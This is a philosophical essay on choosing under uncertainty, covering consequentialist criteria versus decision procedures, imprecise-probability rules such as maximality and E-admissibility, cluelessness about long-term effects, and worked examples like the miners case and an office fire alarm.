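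In *The Impossibility of Maximizing Good Consequences*, Crocker gives the example of his last lecture on ethics. He arrived on time, but he could have stayed in his office, entered the winning numbers in an online lottery, and given the money to charity. Nothing prevented him from typing those numbers. He adds that small differences between acts can grow into large ones in the distant future, so the best act is likely to be a strange one that nobody would think of.

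Aiming for the best possible act would be a mistake. In a lottery where players choose six numbers from 49, there are 13,983,816 possible tickets, and a ticket with one wrong number does not win the jackpot. Crocker argues that, similarly, an act that closely resembles the best one may have bad consequences. He thinks consequentialists should drop the ideal of the best of all possible acts and compare the alternatives that people can reasonably consider in the time they have. A basketball coach can sensibly tell the team to score as many points as possible even if there is no definite maximum.

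If Wiland is right, showing that a better act exists is almost no evidence that a rule has led to a bad choice. Suppose a better act exists in 99.9% of the cases where a rule has led to a good choice and in all the cases where it has led to a bad one. Someone who thought good and bad choices equally likely, and then learned that a better act existed, should raise the probability of a bad choice from 50% to about 50.03%. To learn more, they would need to know how much better the other act was, or whether people could have found it.

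*The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* uses statistics to argue that the consequences people can foresee are an extremely poor guide to how good an act's consequences are overall. It challenges the assumption that unforeseen good and bad effects roughly cancel out. Suppose that one act foreseeably saves one more life than another, and that the difference between their unforeseen effects follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The act that looks better then has only about a 50.4% chance of being better overall. But it still saves one more life in expectation, because the difference between the unforeseen effects averages zero. On these numbers, people should choose it, even though it will often turn out to be the worse act.

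Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, goes further and doubts that there is usually any fact about which act would have been better. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. If they had gone to the pub, they would have arrived at some exact time, but there is no fact about which one. A difference of a millisecond could change which children people later conceive, and so whether the distant future is wonderful or terrible. Hájek concludes that it is not true that going to the pub would have been better, or that it would have been worse. He argues that this holds even if the laws of nature fix everything that follows from an exact starting point, because "going to the pub" does not specify one.

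Wiland and Hájek cannot both be right about ordinary choices, because Wiland relies on facts about what unperformed acts would have led to, and Hájek denies that ordinary choices come with such facts. Neither view gives much help to a critic of a prioritization rule. If such facts exist, better alternatives are so common that pointing one out proves little. If they do not, the critic cannot say that the rule's followers passed up a better future, and has to compare the probable effects of the alternatives instead. The miners case avoids Hájek's problem because its description specifies how many people each option would save.

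### The best reply for objectivists

Objectivists think that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, including those they do not know. Kolodny and MacFarlane mention the obvious worry that this kind of ought is useless to someone deciding what to do. Objectivists often reply that people can reasonably believe they ought to do something if it is probably the best option. This reply covers many ordinary decisions but fails in the mine case, where the rescuer should choose the one option that is certain not to be best.

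A stronger reply is that some objective mistakes are worse than others. Leaving both shafts open saves 10 fewer lives than the best option. Blocking one shaft saves either as many lives as the best option or 100 fewer, an expected shortfall of 50. A rescuer who cares about doing what they objectively ought to do, and who wants to avoid grave mistakes more than minor ones, will therefore leave both shafts open. The option with the smallest expected shortfall always has the highest expected value, because the expected value of the best outcome is the same whichever option a person takes.

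Objectivists can also explain why people look for more information and ask for advice. A rescuer already knows which option is best on the present evidence, but asks where the miners are in order to save them. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom Muñoz and Spencer quote, thought that someone who asks her for moral advice wants her to find out what is the case, not merely what they believe is the case. An adviser who knows where the miners are would not help by telling the rescuer to block neither shaft because that is best on the rescuer's own evidence.

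A test in Andrić's *The Case of the Miners* (2013) seems to favour the other side. Suppose that the rescuers block neither shaft, lose one miner out of ten, and then learn that the miners were in shaft A. Andrić thinks they should still say that they did the right thing. He thinks that if they had instead blocked shaft A and saved everyone by luck, they should feel guilty about the risk they took. He contrasts them with Oedipus, who unknowingly killed his father and married his mother, and later judged that what he had done was wrong. For Andrić, saying that the rescuers "ought" to have saved everyone means only that this would have been the best outcome, much as people say that an earthquake ought not to have happened.

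An objectivist can answer that Andrić is judging how well the rescuers decided, not whether they chose the best act. His claim that lucky rescuers would deserve blame is plausible, but it counts against objectivism only if people deserve blame solely for objectively wrong acts. Objectivists have good reason to deny this, since they can blame someone for a reckless gamble that pays off.

Objectivism is therefore compatible with choosing well under uncertainty, but it does not justify abandoning a strategy merely because it is suboptimal. An objectivist can say that the cautious rescuers ought to have blocked shaft A. But to persuade them to block it before they know where the miners are, the objectivist would have to give them evidence that raises their confidence that the miners are in A above 90%.

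## Choosing when no single probability is justified

The 90% threshold in the miners case only helps rescuers who can say how confident they are. Suppose one witness saw the miners walking towards shaft A, another heard voices from shaft B, and the rescuer has no idea how reliable either witness is. The rescuer might reasonably put the probability of shaft A at 40% or at 70%, with no evidence favouring either number. People who forecast the effects of AI policies face the same problem, because they have few similar cases to learn from.

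### Sets of probabilities

Standard decision theory represents a person's beliefs with a single probability function, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Theories of imprecise probability instead use the set of all probability functions that the person's evidence does not rule out.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. Three of the bets on offer pay 4 on tails and nothing on heads, 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and 4 on heads and nothing on tails. The first is best if the probability of heads is below 40%, the second if it is between 40% and two thirds, and the third if it is above two thirds. People could pick a probability from the range and maximize expected value, but their choice of bet would then depend on an arbitrary number. They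 could also average all the probabilities in the range, but they would need a weight for each one, and their evidence may not justify particular weights any more than it justifies a single probability.

With a set of probability functions, an option can have a different expected value on each function, and there may be no option that is best on all of them. Maximality and E-admissibility are two rules for this situation. Maximality rejects an option only if a single rival has a higher expected value on every function. E-admissibility, which *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits to the philosopher Isaac Levi, rejects an option unless it is best or tied for best on at least one function. It can therefore reject an option even if the rival with a higher expected value differs from one function to another.

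Write E(a, P) for the expected value of act a on the function P, and c for the current choice:

- Maximality rejects c if there is an a such that, for every P, E(a, P) > E(c, P).
- E-admissibility rejects c if, for every P, there is an a such that E(a, P) > E(c, P).

The claims about estimators and miners differed by the same change in order, except that P now stands for a probability function instead of the facts. With only two options, the current choice has one alternative, so the rules agree.

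### Two bets and a sure payment

Suppose a person can choose 0.4 for certain, a bet that pays 1 if H is true, or a bet that pays 1 if H is false. The evidence allows any probability of H from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the expected value of each option, and of tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets, at five of these probabilities.

| Probability of H | Sure payment | Bet on H | Bet on not-H | Coin toss between the bets |
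|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Without the coin, for each probability function in the set, at least one bet beats the sure payment, so E-admissibility rejects the sure payment. Maximality permits it, because the bet on H does worse than 0.4 when H is improbable and the bet on not-H does worse when H is probable. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, get the same verdicts with a range of 0.25 to 0.75. They also consider a more pessimistic rule, Γ-maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected value in the set. In the table, this is 0.4 for the sure payment and 0.1 for each bet, so Γ-maximin requires the sure payment, which E-admissibility rejects.

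E-admissibility rejects the sure payment without identifying a better bet. The coin toss answers the worry that this repeats the mistake of the rescuer who blocks a shaft just because blocking one of the shafts is better than blocking neither. The toss is worth 0.5 on every function, because the coin picks the winning bet half the time whether or not H is true. Once the toss is among the options, maximality rejects the sure payment too.

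The earlier condition for guessing between two alternatives was that a right guess must gain more than a wrong one loses. The coin extends this condition to a person who does not know which bet is more likely to win, because it gives them a chance of exactly one half of choosing the winner. Here a right guess gains 0.6 over the sure payment and a wrong one loses 0.4, so the condition is met.

Schervish and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that the set of functions is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of any two functions in it). If an option isn't best on any function in the set, then some mixture of the options that are best on at least one function does better than it on every function.

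This is another existence claim, and the right mixture may take some work to find. Troffaes's coin example includes an option that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and this option is not best under any of the probability functions. An even mixture of the tails bet and the 3-or-2 bet does not beat it under every function, since the mixture is worth only 1.95 if the probability of heads is 70%. But taking the tails bet one time in five and the 3-or-2 bet the other four times is worth 2.4 under every function. Finding these proportions took a little arithmetic because the payoffs were known, whereas someone choosing between research programmes knows neither the payoffs nor all of the options.

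### When people can mix

A funder can mix without tossing a coin if its projects pay off in proportion to the money they receive. It can put half the budget on each bet and get 0.5 for certain. People who judge each bet separately can miss such combinations. In one version of a case the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2010, a person can take a bet that wins $15 if H is false and loses $10 if H is true, and another bet with these payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees $5. But if the probability of H ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, each bet on its own is worse than declining at some probabilities in that range, so someone who applies maximality to one bet at a time may decline both.

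A government that must either pass a law or reject it cannot split its choice like this. It could toss a coin, but the philosopher Jesse Clifton has pointed out a problem. Suppose the coin picks the bet on H. The person now holds something worth between 0.1 and 0.9, and under maximality that is no longer preferable to a sure 0.4. The same is true of the other bet. A coin toss therefore helps only people who will stick to the result once they no longer have a reason to prefer it to the sure 0.4.

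For people who cannot mix the bets, the two rules conflict. E-admissibility requires them to take one of the bets, but whichever one they take may be worth only 0.1 in expectation. They can reasonably keep the sure payment, because the mixture that beats it under every probability function is not available to them.

In the miners case, mixing would not help the rescuer even if it were possible, because tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block does much worse than blocking neither. Blocking neither is best unless the rescuer is more than 90% sure of one shaft, so it passes both rules even if the evidence allows every probability from 0 to 1. With two mirror-image bets, a safe option is best at some probabilities in the middle of the range if it is worth more than half of what a win pays. Saving 90 of 100 miners easily meets this condition, but the sure 0.4 does not.

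The miners case also shows why the set of probability functions has to be convex. Suppose the rescuer consults two experts, one certain that the miners are in A and the other certain that they are in B, and considers only those two probability functions. Blocking neither is then not E-admissible, because blocking A is better on one function and blocking B is better on the other. Yet no way of randomizing between the two shafts saves more than 50 miners in expectation on both functions. Adding the averages of the experts' views, such as a 50% chance for each shaft, makes blocking neither admissible again.

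### Cluelessness about the long-term future

The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that people face two kinds of cluelessness about the long-run effects of their acts, simple and complex. Chappell (2023) explains the difference in *The Cluelessness Objection*. An example of simple cluelessness is that saving a stranger's life today could happen to cause a genocide thousands of years from now, or happen to prevent one. There is no reason to think either is more likely, so Greaves thinks people can reasonably treat them as equally likely and ignore both.

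People face complex cluelessness when they have reasons to think an act will improve the long-term future, other reasons to think the act will worsen it, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. For example, preventing child deaths from malaria may increase the population for a long time, which could be good or bad. It would be arbitrary to assume that these possibilities exactly balance.

Chappell replies that considerations nobody can assess cannot guide action, so people should keep judging that saving a child's life is worth one life in expectation until a sceptic shows that some other estimate is better. This is a good answer to simple cluelessness but is less convincing about population, where people can see considerations on both sides and just do not know how much weight each deserves.

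*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) uses the maximality rule to argue that this kind of uncertainty threatens many of the priorities that effective altruists recommend. One example compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a child's life for an estimated $5,000, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants a sick child's wish for about $7,500. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, raising the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹⁶ means one fewer life in expectation. If the evidence cannot rule out that the malaria donation raises this probability by slightly more than that, compared with the other donation, then the malaria charity is not better on every probability function. Maximality therefore permits either donation, even though the malaria charity seems obviously better. E-admissibility gives the same result if these are the only two options.

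Mogensen does not insist on maximality and is inclined to believe that the usual priorities are right, but it is hard to find a convincing decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty. Chappell suggests rejecting the imprecise probabilities instead. If they imply that people have just as much reason to support a hypothetical "For Malaria Foundation" as the Against Malaria Foundation, he thinks this makes them less reasonable.

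### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extended the problem to outcomes that people have not thought of. They may be unaware of an outcome entirely, or may understand it too coarsely to say how good it would be. "Misaligned AI takes over", for instance, covers a great many different futures. In *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), the argument runs roughly as follows:

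1. To prefer act A to act B on impartial grounds, people need some basis for expecting that an idealized version of themselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such basis for preferring either act.
3. They understand the consequences of every pair of acts too coarsely.
4. Therefore, nobody has impartial grounds for preferring any act to any other.

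DiGiovanni rejects the objection that the good and bad effects people are unaware of cancel out in expectation. Discovering one new effect should change what people expect of the others, so they would no longer cancel out. People who try to do good impartially have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether an intervention helps or harms. People can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion, so it does not follow that nothing matters.

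If the argument succeeds, it leaves no impartial reason to expect better results from MacAskill and Assadi's suggestions than from Maxipok, or the reverse.

The third premise seems the hardest to establish because it has to hold for every pair of acts, including those where one looks plainly worse in almost every way anyone can describe. DiGiovanni recognizes that it is hard to spell out people's intuitions about how much weight past surprises deserve, and so expects criticism of the other two premises to be more productive.

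### The 2026 replies

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of this argument. One reply in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) applies maximality to a pause in AI development. It imagines someone who thinks the probability that a pause would reduce existential risk is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. This person can support a pause, oppose one, or do neither.

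Suppose supporting a pause is worth 1 if a pause reduces the risk and −1 if it does not, opposing one has the opposite values, and doing neither is worth 0. The expected value of support is then −0.1 at the bottom of the range and 0.3 at the top, while that of opposition is 0.1 at the bottom and −0.3 at the top. No option beats another at both ends, so maximality permits all three.

According to the reply, maximality looks only at the extremes and ignores the fact that most of the range favours support, and the person ends up with the same answer as someone who thinks the odds are exactly even. In one respect the person is worse off. A side benefit of 0.01 would make support the best option at exactly even odds, but at the bottom of the person's range support would still be worth −0.09, so maximality would still permit all three options.

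E-admissibility also permits all three, but it permits doing neither only because that option ties for best at a probability of exactly 0.5. If doing neither were worth −0.01, E-admissibility would reject it, and tossing a coin between campaigning for a pause and campaigning against one would have a higher expected value under every probability function. Few people would want to follow this advice. But in practice campaigning takes effort, and counting that effort would make doing neither the best option near the middle of the range.

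The competition drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* that the judges (Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni) had not significantly changed their minds. Elliott Thornley won first prize by arguing that if an act is not best on any probability function, some mixture of acts beats it on all of them, so people do have impartial grounds for preferring one course of action to another. Thornley recommends avoiding such acts and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one function. People can do this by settling on the probabilities they would give if forced to name numbers, and maximizing expected value.

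Thornley also offered a test for acts that are never best. To be best, donating exactly $5.00 to Make-A-Wish would have to be better than donating $4.99 or $5.01, and it is hard to see how reflection could show that it is. But a commenter pointed out that an act can fail to beat similar acts because it ties with them, and Thornley conceded that the test does not rule out acts.

In another of Thornley's examples, a person choosing between A and B remembers once thinking of an option C, but has forgotten what it was. The person remembers only that C beats B on every function but does not beat A on every function. Thornley's intuition is that choosing B would be wrong. The two bets give a reason to doubt this. Let B be the sure 0.4, A the bet on H, and C a sure 0.45. Someone who chooses A over B because C would have been better gives up a sure 0.4 for a bet that may be worth only 0.1. The memory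 of C is a good reason to try to recall what it was, but not a reason to choose A.

Clifton's main doubt was that an act gets only very weak support from being best on one probability function. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI lab might be best on one function but terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views.

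Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed comparing options by degree. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the pause example, support has a midpoint of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.2, and doing neither has 0 for both. Support is therefore better to degree 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. This method uses information that maximality discards, and small changes in the range no longer turn a complete lack of preference into a firm one. However, Clifton objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse which one comes out better. He also doubted that people know the boundaries of their ranges well enough to calculate even a degree.

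### Robust satisficing

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) argue that people who are clueless about the long-term effects of their choices can still decide rationally by using simple procedures. DiGiovanni replies that a procedure gives no impartial reason to prefer an act unless we have some reason to believe the procedure tracks the act's consequences.

In later work, the same two philosophers examined robust satisficing, a procedure analysts use for long-term policy under deep uncertainty. Analysts set a standard of acceptable performance and look for an option that meets it across a wide range of plausible futures or probability functions. They do not need to know which probability function is right, or which option is best under any given function.

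With the two bets, what robust satisficing favours depends on the expected value that counts as good enough. If the standard is 0.35, the sure payment meets it on every function, while each bet falls short on part of the range. Robust satisficing then favours the sure payment, even though it is not the best option on any function. If the standard is 0.45, the sure payment never meets it, but the coin toss between the bets always does.

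When no option meets the standard across the whole range of probabilities, analysts have to compare how much of the range each option covers. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss the objection that this brings back the kind of probabilities people were supposed to lack. Suppose the standard is 0.45 and there is no coin. The bet on H meets the standard when the probability of H is at least 0.45, and the bet on not-H meets it when that probability is at most 0.55. Each covers about 56% of the range from 0.1 to 0.9, so they seem equally robust. But if analysts measure the same range in odds, from 1/9 to 9, the bet on H covers 92% of it and the bet on not-H covers 12.5%. To choose between these measures, they would have to decide how much weight each part of the range deserves. Mogensen has since written that neither he nor Thorstad was especially convinced by rules that depend on such a measure.

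The objection does not apply when an option meets the standard under every probability function, because then nobody has to measure the range. But few ambitious options will meet it under every function. If the standard in the pause example is to avoid making things worse in expectation, supporting a pause fails at the bottom of the range and opposing one fails at the top. Doing neither is the only option that always passes, and it does so because the example assigns it an expected value of zero.

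## Standards of right action and procedures for choosing

Robust satisficing is a decision procedure, so people should judge it by the results of using it. The same is true of rules for prioritizing AI risks. If a rule fails to select the best act, it is not a correct criterion of rightness, but it may still be the best procedure people have.

### Where the distinction comes from

The idea is much older than the terms. George Berkeley wrote in 1712 that a moral rule is "framed with respect to the good of mankind" but that practice must be "always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*). In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick (1907) warned reformers that the moral rule people now follow may fall short of the ideal and still be "the best that they can be got to obey". Proposing a better rule would then be futile, and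 could even do harm by weakening the old habit without replacing it.

The modern version comes from Bales's *Act-utilitarianism* (1971). Act-utilitarians hold that an act is right if no alternative would do more good. Critics had argued that people who try to apply this standard fail to do the most good. For example, someone who stops to compare all the ways of helping a drowning man has in effect chosen to let him drown. Critics also argued that because calculating is itself an act, a consistent utilitarian would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end.

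Bales replied that these arguments confuse an account of what makes acts right with a method for finding the right ones. A theory can provide the account without the method. A Polish version of the argument in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (Bales 1973) compares ethics with physics. People in a burning building would die if they stopped to work out from Newton's laws whether they could survive a jump, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are no help in dealing with the world.

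*Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) explains why a good procedure relies on simple rules. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow general principles they learned in advance, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they weigh the full details of a case, which lets them settle conflicts between principles and decide whether the principles are good. Intuitive principles have to be simple because people cannot learn very complicated ones, and general because no new situation exactly repeats an old one. Hare compared a person without them to someone who has forgotten how to drive and has to decide from scratch at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and brake.

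He also thought that people under stress easily "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves. Someone in trouble may conclude that a lie would help them a lot and hurt almost no one, because they have overlooked most of the indirect harm.

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton argued that consequentialists should sometimes adopt habits that they know will lead them to act wrongly. For example, people who have the habit of helping at once in an emergency will sometimes make a mistake that they would have noticed if they had stopped to think. They should have the habit anyway, because stopping to think is usually worse, and nobody can train themselves to act quickly in exactly the cases where speed is best. Railton still counts the mistakes as wrong acts, even though they come from the best habit available.

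According to Portmore's *Consequentialism*, the traditional criterion is that an act is permissible only if no available alternative has a better outcome. An act therefore fails the criterion if even one better alternative exists, whether or not anyone can say what it is. One better alternative also refutes any rule offered as a statement of what makes acts right. If Maxipok were such a statement, MacAskill and Assadi's world government example would refute it. But Bostrom offered Maxipok as an aid to prioritization, and a procedure fails only if the same people could follow another one with better results.

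### Comparing rules by the value of adopting them

Write V(R) for the expected value of having a particular group of people adopt rule R. Then

V(R) = Σ p(s) · q(a | s, R) · v(a, s) − t(R) + e(R),

where the sum covers every situation s that the group might face and every act a that it might perform. Here p(s) is the probability of the situation, v(a, s) is the value of doing a in that situation, and q(a | s, R) is the probability that people who have adopted R will do a when they are in it. Because q describes what people will do, and not what the rule tells them to do, it takes account of their mistakes in applying the rule. The cost of the time they spend on applying it is t(R), and e(R) is the value of its effects on what other people do.

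To show that people should replace R with another rule S, a critic has to show that V(S) exceeds V(R) by enough to outweigh the downsides of switching. Showing that R leads to a worse act than S in some situation, or even in most, is not enough.

Suppose an office fire alarm sounds 100 times, five of them for real fires, and the staff leave every time. If the disruption from one evacuation counts as 1, the average harm to the staff from staying inside during a fire is 400. A critic points out that the staff would have done better to stay at their desks on 95 occasions, and proposes a new rule that they should leave unless the alarm is false.

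With perfect judgement, the staff would evacuate only five times under this rule. But suppose they judge only nine in ten alarms correctly, whether or not there is a fire. On average, they will then evacuate for 9.5 false alarms and 4.5 fires, and stay inside for 0.5 fires. Each check adds a loss of 0.1. Visitors to the office do whatever the staff do, and they lose another 100 each time they stay inside during a fire.

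| Cost per 100 alarms | Always leave | New rule with perfect judgement | New rule in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuations | 100 | 5 | 14 |
| Harm to staff who stay during a fire | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Checking | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Harm to visitors who copy them | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 5 | 274 |

The new rule would cost a twentieth as much as the old one with perfect judgement, but in use it costs almost three times as much. Its cost in use depends mainly on how many fires the staff miss. It would be 24.5 if they missed none, and each 1% of fires missed adds about 25, so the new rule is better only if they miss fewer than about 3% of fires.

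The critic's evidence was that the old rule leads to the wrong act 95 times out of 100. The new rule, as the staff apply it, leads to the right act 90 times out of 100 but still does much worse than the old one. Bales suggested measuring a practical rule by whether adopting it increases the number of right acts, which would favour the new rule here. Railton gives a better measure in a footnote, the balance of gains and losses. He says the frequency of right acts settles the matter only in the unusual case where every act has the same amount at stake.

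### Rule worship

Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, calls it "rule worship" to keep a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good. He argues that people who support a rule because it promotes happiness have no reason to keep it when they know that doing so will reduce happiness. The fact that the rule usually works gives them no reason either, because they already know that this case is an exception. Smart does not object to using rules as rough guides when people have no time to think, or when thinking is not worth the effort.

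Suppose someone in the office hears the alarm, smells burnt toast, and is convinced there is no fire. Staying avoids one evacuation if they are right, but does as much harm as 500 evacuations if they are wrong, counting the visitors. So they should stay only if the chance of a fire is less than 1 in 500. Of the 86 alarms that the staff judge to be false, an average of 0.5 are fires, or about 1 in 170. The staff should therefore leave even when they judge an alarm to be false, although such judgements are right more than 99% of the time.

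This answers much of Smart's charge. He describes people who know that breaking the rule is better, but people often cannot distinguish knowing this from feeling sure of it. If they decide to break the rule whenever they know that breaking it is better, in practice they will break it whenever they feel sure. If Hare is right about how people reason under stress, they will feel sure most easily when leaving is most inconvenient.

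The charge of rule worship succeeds, however, when people can reliably recognise the exception. Suppose the building manager tests the alarm once a year, at nine on the first Monday in March, and 20 of the 95 false alarms are these tests. A fire is very unlikely to start at that moment, and anyone with a calendar and a clock can tell when it is. Following "Leave unless it's the annual test" reduces the total loss from 100 to 80. Staff who know about the tests but still file out for each one because the rule requires it are worshipping the rule.

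The staff know that the other 75 false alarms occur, but not how to recognize them. They can't write these exceptions into the rule, because "leave unless leaving is pointless" does not tell anyone when to stay. But they can use the frequency of these exceptions to judge how much effort to put into identifying them. Even with the exception for annual tests, they evacuate 80 times for every 100 alarms, and only five of these evacuations are for fires. A detector that always showed whether there was a fire would therefore be worth, at most, the trouble of 75 unnecessary evacuations for every 100 alarms.

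Sometimes people should not make an exception even when they can recognise one. Railton's example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife Linda and usually sees her every other week. One week she seems depressed, and he makes an extra trip to be with her. He knows he could do more good by staying at home and sending the fare to Oxfam, which would use it to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton thinks Juan's trip may be the wrong act but come from the right character. If Juan were the kind of person who would stay at home and send the money, he would be less devoted to Linda, and he might become more cynical and do less good over his life.

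This defence relies on how hard it is for people to change one part of their character without changing the rest. It gives much less support to a foundation that refuses to make exceptions to its funding policy, because the trustees can usually add a clause to a written policy without changing their character. They need some other reason to refuse, such as evidence that applicants would exploit the exception.

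Hare objected to calling moral principles "rules of thumb". Engineers and navigators, who used the phrase first, mean a device for saving time and thought, which they set aside without qualms. People find it harder to set moral principles aside. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards about what is in it. He is sure he ought to lie, but he feels guilty anyway, and thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

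Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb. If he meant this in the engineers' sense, donors who have time to examine a project thoroughly can set Maxipok aside whenever they find a better option. But donors might also use Maxipok to resist the feel-good projects Bostrom warned about. In that case, they should hesitate to make an exception, especially for a project they already like.

### Standards that nobody can apply

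To compare procedures by their results, people have to apply the criterion to the procedures. The philosopher Holly Smith has written about whether people can use moral principles. Roughly, a principle is usable if people can use it to reach a decision, given the beliefs they have. "Do whatever will do the most good" is often unusable because people do not know which act that is. One remedy is to give them simpler rules. But somebody then has to work out which rules do the most good, and people who can't predict the results of an act may be no better at predicting the results of adopting a rule.

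Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, likens telling people to respond to global warming by maximizing pleasure minus pain to a professor telling a student to "write a better paper". He nonetheless argues that utilitarianism need not be a bad or false theory. A professor can be right about what makes papers good even if the student learns nothing from that advice.

Chappell, in *Option Ranges* (not the Chappell who replied to the cluelessness objection), argues that maximizing consequentialism fails even as a criterion:

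1. People always have indefinitely many options, because between any two similar options there is another.
2. So nobody can survey all of their options to see which is best.
3. So nobody can ever know that an act is the best one available.
4. So nobody can apply the criterion, whether to choose an act or to judge one afterwards.
5. So the theory is empty.

The first premise holds even for people with very little freedom. Chappell's example is a paralysed man who can move only one finger. He has more options than moving it or keeping it still, because he could tap out a translation of the *Iliad* in Morse code.

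The philosopher John Skorupski objects that the best option is sometimes obvious, such as leaving a building when a bomb is about to go off inside. Chappell replies that leaving is obviously right on the information people have, but not obviously best, since someone may have booby-trapped the exits or put a larger bomb outside.

Chappell also doesn't think it helps to appeal to expected consequences, because the agent's own expectations may be mistaken, and those of an ideal agent who is always right are no different from the actual consequences. This leaves out the expectations that the evidence supports, which can be reasonable without always being right. Even so, nobody can compare the expected values of indefinitely many options.

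The argument goes wrong at its fourth step. Nobody can check that an act is better than every alternative, but finding one better alternative is enough to show that an act is not the best. People can also use the criterion to compare any two acts they can describe. Chappell accepts that people can list a few options, score them and choose the winner, but points out that such reasoning is not distinctively consequentialist and that the list is never complete.

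The same difficulty affects claims about procedures. Chappell notes that consequentialists cannot show that their decision procedure is the best one without surveying all the others, which nobody can do. Defenders of Maxipok therefore cannot show that it is the best possible procedure, but they can still argue that people do better with it than with a particular alternative.

Such a comparison requires choosing which rules to include, and Chappell warns that people can settle the result in advance by choosing a convenient list. One of Chappell's examples is Dudley, a shipwrecked sailor who argued for killing one of the crew for food because it was better for one to die than for all to die. His companions replied that they would see a ship tomorrow. Similarly, a choice only between keeping Maxipok as it is and replacing it with one particular principle leaves out amending it or searching for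 a better principle.

### Evidence against a procedure

Critics may object that this distinction protects every rule from criticism. Whenever a rule leads to a bad result, its defenders can say that it is only a procedure, that every procedure sometimes fails, and that people would have done worse without it. An astrologer could defend horoscopes the same way. Bales accepts that a utilitarian could logically choose by horoscope, but in practice he advises looking at which ways of choosing have proved useful in similar situations.

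Railton says it is an empirical question which procedures people should use, and when. A consequentialist who recommended a procedure regardless of its consequences would be guilty of "decision procedure worship" and contradict their own theory. So people who defend a rule as a procedure should be able to say what evidence would make them give it up.

The office staff could log their guesses about each alarm while still leaving every time. If they correctly identified 99% of the fires, and their other results stayed the same, the new rule's expected loss would be about 49 per 100 alarms, and they should adopt it. They would need a long log because fires are rare, but they could test the new rule safely because they would not have to follow it during the test.

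A list of cases where a rule led to the wrong act is weaker evidence. The 95 false alarms show how much the staff could gain from better information, but not that they should stay inside. The list is more useful if many of the cases share a feature that people could have recognised in advance, as the annual tests do. The critic can then write a new rule that takes account of that feature and compare the new rule's results with the old one's.

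Changed conditions can also give reason to doubt a rule. Sidgwick thought that a rapid change could make some of a community's moral habits "useless or pernicious", even if they had suited its circumstances perfectly. Similarly, a rule that directs money to a neglected problem may go on doing so after other donors have started to fund it. Sidgwick also warned against trusting a rule merely because people have followed it for generations, since they may have cared about too few of those it affected, or blamed its bad effects on something else. He wanted utilitarians to make "a thorough revision" of common moral rules, even though he expected some of the flawed ones to be the best that people would obey.

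A rule like Maxipok is much harder to test, because nobody can record the existential catastrophes it has prevented. But people can test some of the terms in V(R) separately. For example, a foundation could ask several teams to rank the same 50 proposals by how much they would reduce existential risk. If the rankings had little in common, most of the teams would have to be misapplying Maxipok, whatever the correct ranking was. Close agreement would be weaker evidence in Maxipok's favour, since the teams could all be making the same mistake. The foundation could also record how long the teams took, and repeat the exercise with the rule a critic proposes instead.

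## Satisficing, the cost of search and the accuracy of simple rules

Applying a rule takes time, and so does looking for a better one. A foundation that evaluated every possible project before making a grant would never make one. It has to stop at some point, and whenever it does, some of the projects it has not examined are probably better. Whether it stopped too soon depends on how much time another evaluation would have taken and what it would probably have found.

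### Simon's model of search

Economists traditionally described people as knowing all their options and calculating which is best. In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that there was no evidence that people do this, or even can, in choices of any complexity. In his model, options often arrive one at a time. Someone selling a house, for example, may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one comes. The seller sets an acceptance price, such as $15,000, and takes the first offer that meets or exceeds it. Psychologists call a standard like this an aspiration level.

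An obvious objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. A seller with an offer of $16,000 can only guess whether anyone will offer more.

People adjust their aspiration level with experience. They raise it when they easily find satisfactory options. When they struggle to find any, they lower it and so eventually find something acceptable. They can also respond to failure by considering options they had ignored.

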